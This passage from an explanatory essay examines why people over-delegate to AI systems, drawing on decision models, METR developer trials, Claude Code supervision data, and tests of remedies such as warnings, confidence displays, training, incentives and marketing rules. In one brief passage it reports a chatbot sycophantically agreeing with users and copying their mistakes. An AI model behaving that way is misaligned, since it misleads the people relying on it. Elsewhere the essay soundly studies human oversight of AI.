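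Underestimating α can also reduce a worker's output. When the AI succeeds 63% of the time, a worker who underestimates α by half gets 0.547 successes an hour, compared with 0.632 for a well-informed worker. A worker who overestimates α twofold does as well as the well-informed one. Underestimation is the worse mistake once the AI no longer needs checking, although overestimation is more dangerous before then.

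The guarantee also depends on the worker's estimate rising when the AI improves. Suppose a well-informed worker uses an AI that succeeds 29% of the time. An update raises this to 34%, but after one conspicuous mistake the worker decides the new version is useless and goes back to spending 69 minutes on every project. Their reward falls from 0.382 to 0.368. Qi and Wang exclude this case by assuming the worker always underestimates α by the same proportion.

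An employer may prefer a recruiter who underrates the AI. Dell’Acqua proves that such a recruiter makes more accurate decisions, because they read applications that a well-informed recruiter would skip. In the earlier example, a recruiter who mistakes the 75% AI for a 65% one reads 88% of applications instead of 60%, and their accuracy rises from 96% to 99.7%. But their payoff drops from 0.84 to 0.82. If the AI had improved from 65% to 75% without the recruiter noticing, they would still be slightly better off than before the improvement.

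### Two results that need no wrong belief about the AI

Closer alignment can also hurt a user who has no mistaken beliefs about the system and does not change how much they check. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, consider an algorithm that picks a shortlist and leaves the final choice to the user. In their example, Alice chooses among three routes. She usually recognizes the best one, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second-best for it. If a map application ranks the routes exactly as she does and shows her the top two, she still chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whereas she always chooses correctly if it shows her the best and the worst.

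Song and colleagues prove that when only the best option has value to the user, the most helpful algorithm puts that option first and ranks the others in reverse order. Disagreement about the best option always hurts the user. An update that brought the application's ranking closer to Alice's could therefore leave her worse off, but her mistake is about the routes. She could know everything about how the application works and still confuse two similar routes.

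A developer's attempt to align a system can also make the system itself worse. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually much more harmful than a false alarm, so developers often train a diagnostic AI to treat missed cases as more serious errors. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, find that this backfires in both applications they study. They get better results by training the AI without regard to how much each kind of error matters to the user, then adjusting its predictions to account for this afterward.

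Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things a classifier learns in training: how to tell cases apart, and which answer to give when it is unsure. Correctly weighting the errors steers the choice of answer but can weaken the incentive to learn to tell cases apart. For example, if missed cases count for far more than false alarms, an AI can score well by flagging almost everyone, and gains little from learning to identify the patients who are ill.

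## Whether experience and further progress end the harm

The harm from over-delegation could be temporary. People who delegate too much should notice the bad results and cut back, and a system that keeps improving may eventually become as good as they already think it is. But users can learn only from mistakes they discover, and improvement justifies their trust only if they don't start delegating tasks the system does worse.

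### Mistakes that users never see

A shopper who opens every parcel soon finds out how well an assistant chooses, but in some jobs people find out only some of the time whether a system was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only by performing the biopsy. Otherwise, their opinion of the machine stays the same.

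In an invented example, 70 of every 100 patients sent to a surgeon need an operation, and operating is worthwhile if a patient is at least 70% likely to need it. The surgeon judges 80% of patients correctly and a machine judges 70% correctly, whether or not the patient needs the operation. The surgeon knows their own accuracy but thinks the machine's could be either 70% or 90%. The surgeon does best to follow the machine if they think 90% is more likely, and to follow their own judgment otherwise.

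A surgeon who follows the machine's advice operates on 58 of every 100 patients, and 49 of those 58 turn out to need surgery. To the surgeon, the machine therefore seems to be right 84% of the time. It is also wrong about 21 of the 42 patients it advises against operating on, but the surgeon sends all 42 home and never learns which of them needed surgery.

A correct recommendation to operate is 9/7 times as likely from a 90% machine as from a 70% one, and a wrong recommendation is a third as likely. After 100 patients, the surgeon's odds that they have the better machine have typically changed by a factor of

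$$\left(\tfrac{9}{7}\right)^{49}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{9}\approx 11$$

The surgeon makes 30 mistakes per 100 patients instead of 20, yet experience makes them more confident that they are right to follow the machine. If they had learned the outcome for all 100 patients, the odds they give to being right would have fallen by a factor of almost five million.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a user in this position may permanently come to believe that a machine is better than they are when it is worse. With these numbers, this can happen only if more than 65% of cases call for action, and even then it isn't certain. A surgeon who starts out skeptical operates on the patients they would have chosen themselves, sees whether the machine agreed about each one, and gets evidence that points to the truth. An update to the machine could do lasting damage by changing the surgeon's initial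 belief about it. If the surgeon had ignored the machine when it was right only 60% of the time, an improvement to 70% that persuaded them to trust it could permanently lead to ten extra mistakes per 100 patients.

When few cases call for action, the same gap in feedback makes people underrate a good machine. Suppose 20 patients in 100 have a disease, a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is at least 20%, and the machine is right 90% of the time. A doctor who follows it performs 26 biopsies, and eight find nothing. The doctor sees those false alarms but never learns that the machine correctly cleared 72 healthy patients, so they lose faith in it and return to their own judgment. The evidence they see then favors the machine again. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a doctor alternates forever between following the machine and relying on their own judgment. As de Véricourt points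 out in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, people who overrule a machine don't necessarily distrust machines in general.

Both failures require the user to ignore the cases in which they didn't act. The surgeon can't tell what the patients they sent home needed, but they can count them. A 90% accurate machine would have advised against operating on 34 patients in 100, and this one did so for 42. If the surgeon knows that 70% of patients need the operation, that difference would normally be enough to show that the machine is the worse one. De Véricourt and Gurkan's work is mathematical, so it doesn't show whether real doctors take these cases into account.

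### Slow feedback and fast updates

Even with complete feedback, a user can take a long time to correct a wrong belief. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in one report in 20, but its user believes the rate is one in 50. If the user finds out about every mistake, it takes about 185 reports on average before the evidence favors the true rate over the believed one by 20 to 1. At ten reports a week, that is more than four months, plus the time it takes to discover the mistakes.

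If the true error rate is one in 20 and half of the mistakes never surface, the user sees a rate of one in 40. That fits a rate of one in 50 better than a rate of one in 20, so a user who doesn't allow for hidden mistakes becomes more confident in the wrong figure of one in 50 as reports accumulate.

The assistant may also change in the meantime. METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 (METR, 2026). Seven weeks later it published one of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above another recent model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). The user in the example would have read 70 reports in those seven weeks. What they had learned would still help with a new model, but only as far as its mistakes resembled the old one's. Professional evaluators have trouble keeping up too, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)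 note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Qi and Wang give similar reasons for treating misperception as "fundamental rather than transient". They add that people use the same AI for very different tasks, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the next. These obstacles can make wrong beliefs persist, but they don't all lead to over-delegation. Qi and Wang also mention patients who think their case is too unusual for a machine, and those patients will delegate too little. Lasting over-delegation is most likely where a system's failures are harder to see than its successes.

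### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

The METR trial that Qi and Wang cite shows how people can misjudge AI's help even after many hours of using it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

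The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

Nobody had to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. Well-informed developers who cared only about speed would not have used it when it slowed them down, so they would have been about as fast as without it. The slowdown is therefore a sign of over-delegation, at least in terms of time. But the developers may not have been worse off overall, because some said that working with AI took less effort, and METR paid them $150 an hour, so slower work didn't reduce their hourly pay.

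The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long each task would take. Their predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so, like the surgeon, they lack half of the evidence they would need to correct their mistake. Becker and colleagues also found no clear sign that developers got faster with AI over their first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

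*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models materially speed up developers.

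By then, the developers could also predict to some extent where AI would help. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' belief that AI saves time seems to have come true within about a year, but probably more because the tools improved than because the developers learned to judge them.

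People may still overestimate how much they gain. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. They put the gain in value a year earlier at 1.3 times, although METR had measured a slowdown at that time among a different group, experienced developers doing different work. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and both had overstated their gains.

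Unlike these studies, a small pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares a better AI with a worse one. Participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The better model clearly helped, but harm is least likely on a task like this, because users can check the program's running time at once and most mistakes are easy to notice.

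### How experienced users supervise agents

If experience taught people to supervise AI well, experienced users should use it differently from new ones. Anthropic studied this in early 2026 using data from Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the study, gives a figure of more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

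These figures are consistent with users sensibly changing how they supervise the agent. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake at that point, so they have less need to interrupt than users who let the agent run and have to step in when it goes wrong. But the figures don't show how many mistakes either group catches, and a 9% interruption rate could be too low. Users who had bad experiences may also have quit long before their 750th session, in which case the comparison partly reflects who stayed rather than what people learned.

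The longest Claude Code sessions nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, with no jump when new models came out. This is some evidence against the idea that users rush to delegate after each update, although sudden changes by individuals at different times could also produce a steady trend.

Anthropic thinks users are, if anything, too cautious. It uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what its models could do alone and what people let them do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic cites as evidence METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a success rate of 50%. At that rate, leaving the agent's work unchecked is worthwhile only if a failure does no more harm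 than a success does good. A programmer who checks a five-hour task at several points may therefore be giving the agent the right amount of freedom.

Evidence outside programming is limited. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, only 48% of participants' answers were right, and their belief in their answers exceeded that figure by 35 percentage points. With 21 to 36 people in each survey and no comparison group, the study can't show what caused the overconfidence, but months of daily use had evidently not eliminated it. Similarly, regular AI users in the experiment by He and colleagues predicted the chatbot's choices no better than other people did.

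### Harm in a middle range of quality

Progress could end the harm even if users never learn. In the models of over-delegation described so far, a system that improves uniformly leaves people worse off than having no AI only while its quality is middling. People ignore an obviously poor system or check its work carefully, and trusting a very good one does them little harm. For example, the saver who underestimated the AI's errors by half broke even once its typical error fell to 0.86 times that of their habit. If the machine became more accurate than the surgeon, following it would no longer be a mistake, and the remaining danger would be that the surgeon hesitates to follow it.

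Where the middle range lies depends on the task. In Qi and Wang's model of a worker who checks an AI's projects, a well-informed worker stops checking once the AI's success rate reaches

$$\frac{t_0}{1+t_0}$$

where t₀ is the setup time in hours. With a one-hour setup, that is 50%, but with a nine-hour setup it is 90%. A failed project wastes the time spent setting it up, so the longer the setup, the more a check is worth.

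The table shows what happens to a worker who thinks the AI's scale helps twice as much as it does. The figures are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

| Setup time | AI's success rate when this worker stops checking | Worse off than without AI when the AI's success rate is between | Largest loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29% | 27% and 32% | 8% |
| 3 hours | 50% | 46% and 52% | 4% |
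| 9 hours | 68% | 61% and 72% | 5% |

An AI that succeeds 65% of the time is well above the range of success rates that would harm this worker on projects with a one-hour setup, but it would leave them worse off on projects with a nine-hour setup. Someone who did well with an AI on small projects and then gave it large ones could go from gaining to losing even as the AI improved. The AI would probably also succeed less often on the larger projects, so they could lose even after an update that raised its success rate on projects of every size.

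An improvement on average can still do harm outside the middle range. In the hospital example, the AI's few remaining errors fell on patients whose results the doctor didn't check. Further progress limits this harm because fewer errors remain, but a single error in a dose or a payment can still be serious.

### Harder tasks in 2026

Between early 2025 and early 2026, AI apparently went from slowing developers down to speeding them up in METR's experiments, so the programming tasks tested there may have left the harmful range. But people now give AI much larger jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of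 projects when the index began, and Fable 5 now succeeds on 15.8%.

If those success rates applied in Qi and Wang's model, even a worker who overestimated the AI twofold would have gained from this improvement, because they would still check most of its work. The losses begin at higher success rates, so AI may have yet to reach the harmful range for whole freelance projects.

AI is further along with office tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar. It scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score is roughly a success rate, leaving such a task unchecked makes sense only when an unnoticed failure does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a success does good. A misplaced calendar entry might meet that condition, but a customer record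 with the wrong bank details probably wouldn't, and the error might go unnoticed for months.

The newest models also fall short on professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A user who relied on the index could expect too much of them.

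Epoch tested the models on the kind of work it does itself, where its staff know what a good result looks like. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary users of the newest models notice such shortcomings before acting on the results.

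## What could reduce the harm

The most direct remedy for a user's wrong belief about an AI is to correct the belief. In the model by He and colleagues, if all users have the same tastes, even a partial correction never leaves a user worse off. The saver delegates a decision when researching it would cost more than r²b², the loss they expect from the AI. As the correction raises r toward 1, the saver takes back decisions that cost less than b² to research. They lost b² on each of these when they delegated it, so they gain by taking it back.

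Suppose the saver's habit has an average loss of 1, as before, and research costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The AI's average loss, b², is 2. The figures below follow from the model but do not appear in the paper.

| r (1 = correct belief) | Decisions delegated | Saver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 96% | 1.91 |
| 0.30 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 0.50 | 61% | 1.30 |
| 0.70 | 38% | 1.01 |
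| Above 0.71 | 0% | 0.63 |

The harm falls most when r passes 0.71, because the saver then realizes that the AI does worse than their habit and stops using it. This cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.63. A saver who starts with r at 0.15, within the range that He and colleagues measured, would avoid less than a fifth of the harm by doubling r.

When users have different preferences, correcting only one of a user's mistakes about the AI can backfire, because that mistake may have been canceling out another. Suppose an AI always invests $100 more than the average saver wants, and a particular saver also wants to invest $100 more than average. This saver thinks the AI's bias is only $50, but also thinks the AI shifts another $50 toward their own preference, so they correctly expect it to invest the amount they want. If someone tells them only about the true bias, they will expect the AI to invest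 $50 too much and will start researching decisions they could have safely delegated.

In Qi and Wang's model, correct beliefs always help the worker but can reduce the employer's profit. Suppose the AI succeeds on half of all projects, setup takes an hour, and the worker thinks the AI's scale helps half as much as it does. In 100 hours, the worker finishes 62 projects, and 45 succeed. With correct beliefs, the worker would stop checking and finish 100, and 50 would succeed. If the employer earns $100 from each success and pays $20 for the AI on each project, correcting the worker's beliefs lowers profit from about $3,280 to $3,000. But correcting workers who overestimate the AI raised profit in all of Qi and Wang's calculations.

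### Warnings, confidence displays and training

It is hard to correct people's beliefs without making them more or less trusting across the board. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of asking a chatbot about health. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and by more when they dealt specifically with health. But they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

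Participants who knew less about AI trusted it more under the usual disclaimer, and the cards lowered their trust the most. This is encouraging, but the study measured attitudes rather than what people then delegated, and lower trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

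Disclosing a system's accuracy can lead people to rely on it more, according to research reviewed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). That helps people who underrate the system, but an average score could mislead someone whose tasks are harder than average. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving users plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, since a benchmark score may mean little to them.

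Showing new users some of an AI's typical failures might reduce over-delegation. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Showing failures could also discourage new users from using the system for tasks it does well.

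A confidence display could tell users which answers to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several displays on visual reasoning puzzles. People who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. But they also agreed with fewer of its right answers, 75.8% versus 84.2%. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, and none of the displays clearly made people more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone did.

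Expressing uncertainty may also help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing. Neither approach can work if the AI is as confident when wrong as when right, as GPT-5-mini was in the experiment described earlier.

Training has had mixed results. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). The students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this rate. The text also led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations, according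 to the University of Warwick's summary of the paper.

A workshop with more practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school, 76 of whom had spent two hours learning about chatbots and practicing how to judge prompts and answers. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also scored modestly higher. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

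Using an AI better doesn't always lead to better decisions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 people to write prompts and also taught some of them how to stop a chatbot from simply agreeing with them. The chatbot became less likely to copy this group's mistakes exactly, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who had only the general training.

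### Advice at the right moment

Designers can also change when the system gives advice, rather than trying to change users' beliefs. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people each estimate how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. One group got no advice. Participants in the other groups made their own estimate first and could revise it if they then saw an algorithm's. For one of these groups, a second program showed the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than the participant's.

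The table's accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error. Noti and Chen count a defendant as high-risk if the estimate is above 30%.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | Safe defendants rated high-risk | Risky defendants rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
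| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice improved accuracy, but it also led people to miss more risky defendants. Among 100 defendants, 30 of whom would break their terms, it produces about 11 fewer false alarms and three more misses than constant advice. Constant advice is better for anyone who considers a miss more than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

Noti and Chen also find that people respond more strongly to advice when it is rare. People adopted the algorithm's estimate 74% of the time when the program showed it selectively, compared with 31% when the program always showed it. This helps if the program chooses the right moments, but it also makes bad advice more dangerous.

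Making people think first may help by itself. In an earlier experiment with the same task, participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. But when their first estimate was better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's estimate made theirs worse 32% of the time. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer by giving them more time, and found that this helped. Zhou, Tu and colleagues note that the effects of such interventions vary between tasks and users.

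Thinking first also uses up the time delegation is meant to save. A shopper who has to pick a product before seeing the assistant's choice has already done most of the work. This remedy is therefore better suited to doctors and judges, who have to consider the case anyway.

### Simpler signals

Less detailed advice can lead to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan specialists predict which applicants would repay on time. Some saw an AI's exact score for each applicant, while others saw only whether the score was above 50%. The simpler signal made specialists four percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than the exact score did. It also made them six points more accurate than they were without AI.

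Simplifying the signal works by grouping cases people tend to misjudge with cases they get right. Suppose a specialist gives the AI too little weight and rejects an applicant who scores 60%, whom they should approve. If they learn only that the score is above 50%, the same message also covers applicants who score 90%, so it is stronger evidence on average than a score of 60% and may persuade them to approve.

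The theory applies to people who trust an AI too much or too little, but the experiment is better evidence for the second group, because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't and could have done better by following it more. Men gained almost four times as much from AI assistance as women did, and Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the best signal for each person would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points.

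*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that compared ways of using an AI's predictions. When people made every decision, they did best with the AI's exact probability estimate, though a simpler, three-level signal worked about equally well. Accuracy was higher still when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate in those remaining cases made almost no difference.

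These participants relied too little on the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They needed to delegate more. The best division of work also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the older GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

### A deliberately weaker AI

A provider could hold back an improvement that would lead users to delegate too much. Athey and colleagues and Dell'Acqua's recruiter study suggest that employers may sometimes prefer a less accurate AI because it keeps people putting in effort. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI seemed confident, but this effect was too small to outweigh the benefit of more precise information.

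Withholding an improvement also hurts everyone who would have used it well. In the opening example, keeping the old assistant would save the shopper who overreacted to the update $65 a year, but it would cost a well-informed shopper $60. Keeping it would therefore help shoppers as a group only if more than 48% of them were as badly misled as the shopper who overreacted. If the provider could instead convince everyone of the new assistant's true shortfall, every shopper would be $80 a year better off than if they shopped by hand.

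A weaker AI may not even protect the people it is meant to protect. The saver who underestimates the AI's errors by half does worse with an AI whose typical error is 1.9 than with one whose typical error is 1.41, because they delegate to both. A downgrade helps them only if it makes the AI bad enough for them to stop using it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another case in which a weak AI is worse than none. Suppose a doctor and an AI both base their opinions partly on the same scan. If the doctor treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, the doctor counts the scan twice and becomes overconfident. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI adds too little new information to outweigh the harm from double counting, but a strong one adds enough. In that case, the best policy is to withhold the AI until it is strong enough to help, rather than offer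 a weaker version.

When an update adds new errors, a less drastic option is to retrain the new model so that it still succeeds where the old one did, as described in the section on updates. Providers then give up only part of the improvement.

### Pay and charges

Even workers with correct beliefs may check an AI less than their employer would like. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a worker who can accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. The worker earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost of λ for working alone. They accept the AI's answer when

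$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where P_AI and P_H are the AI's and the worker's chances of being right. If the effort is worth 1 cent and the reward and penalty add up to 10 cents, the worker accepts the AI's answer even when it is up to ten percentage points less likely to be right than their own. That is a sensible choice for the worker, so it is not over-delegation in the sense used here, but it costs the employer accuracy. A bonus of λ/P_H for each problem solved correctly without the AI removes the conflict.

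Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group received no bonus. Another could earn a bonus on every image, and a third only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was the same for all three.

| Bonus for working alone | AI answers accepted | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
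| On every image | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Only when the AI's confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, but some of the drop came from participants only pretending to reject them. With a bonus on every image, participants chose to work alone and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some said they did this to collect the bonus.

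The effect on accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report the differences as highly significant, but the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily arise by chance between groups of 60. The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed suggests that people with this bonus got about 15 images right, compared with 16 for people with no bonus.

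Rewarding accuracy doesn't necessarily correct a wrong belief about the AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong on the questions people had to answer. Financial incentives raised the accuracy of people using it from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% people achieved without AI.

Qi and Wang consider making workers pay part of the AI's cost, so that they attempt fewer projects and check each one more carefully. One example is the worker who thinks the AI's scale helps twice as much as it does, and whose AI succeeds 29% of the time. When each project takes an hour to set up, this worker checks nothing and completes 29 successful projects in 100 hours. If the employer charges them a tenth of a success's value for each project, they spend about 12 minutes checking each one and complete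 35 successful projects in the same time.

The charge improves the worker's output but leaves them poorer. They pay the equivalent of about eight successes, which leaves them with 27, fewer than the 32 they would have achieved without AI. They keep using the AI because they still overestimate it. The employer could return the money as a fixed payment, so that the worker would still have the same incentive to check and would be better off than before.

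Qi and Wang find that charging workers the full cost can raise profit when the AI is cheap. If it is expensive, employers should bear part of the cost, because otherwise workers may stop using it. The risk is greater with workers who underestimate the AI, since they give it up sooner.

### Names, marketing and oversight rules

Governments can limit claims that lead people to expect too much of a system. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain terms for vehicles authorized as self-driving, and makes it an offense to use those terms to market other vehicles. It also prohibits marketing that is likely to confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve, and planned at the time to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

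California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's license to sell cars in the state. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla changed its marketing, and Tesla sued to overturn the ruling.

In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, calling the AI a "black box" instead of giving it a human name reduced over-delegation, though it didn't always lead more people to delegate correctly. A rule on names may also do little for drivers who already own the car and are used to looking away from the road.

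The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of this tendency and to override the output. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for most such systems.

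Making users aware of the problem is unlikely to help much on its own, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Rules that require human oversight can also prevent more accurate arrangements, such as the one in the fact-checking experiment that let the AI decide the cases it was confident about. The people affected by a decision may still want a human to make it, especially if they have no other way to challenge a mistake.
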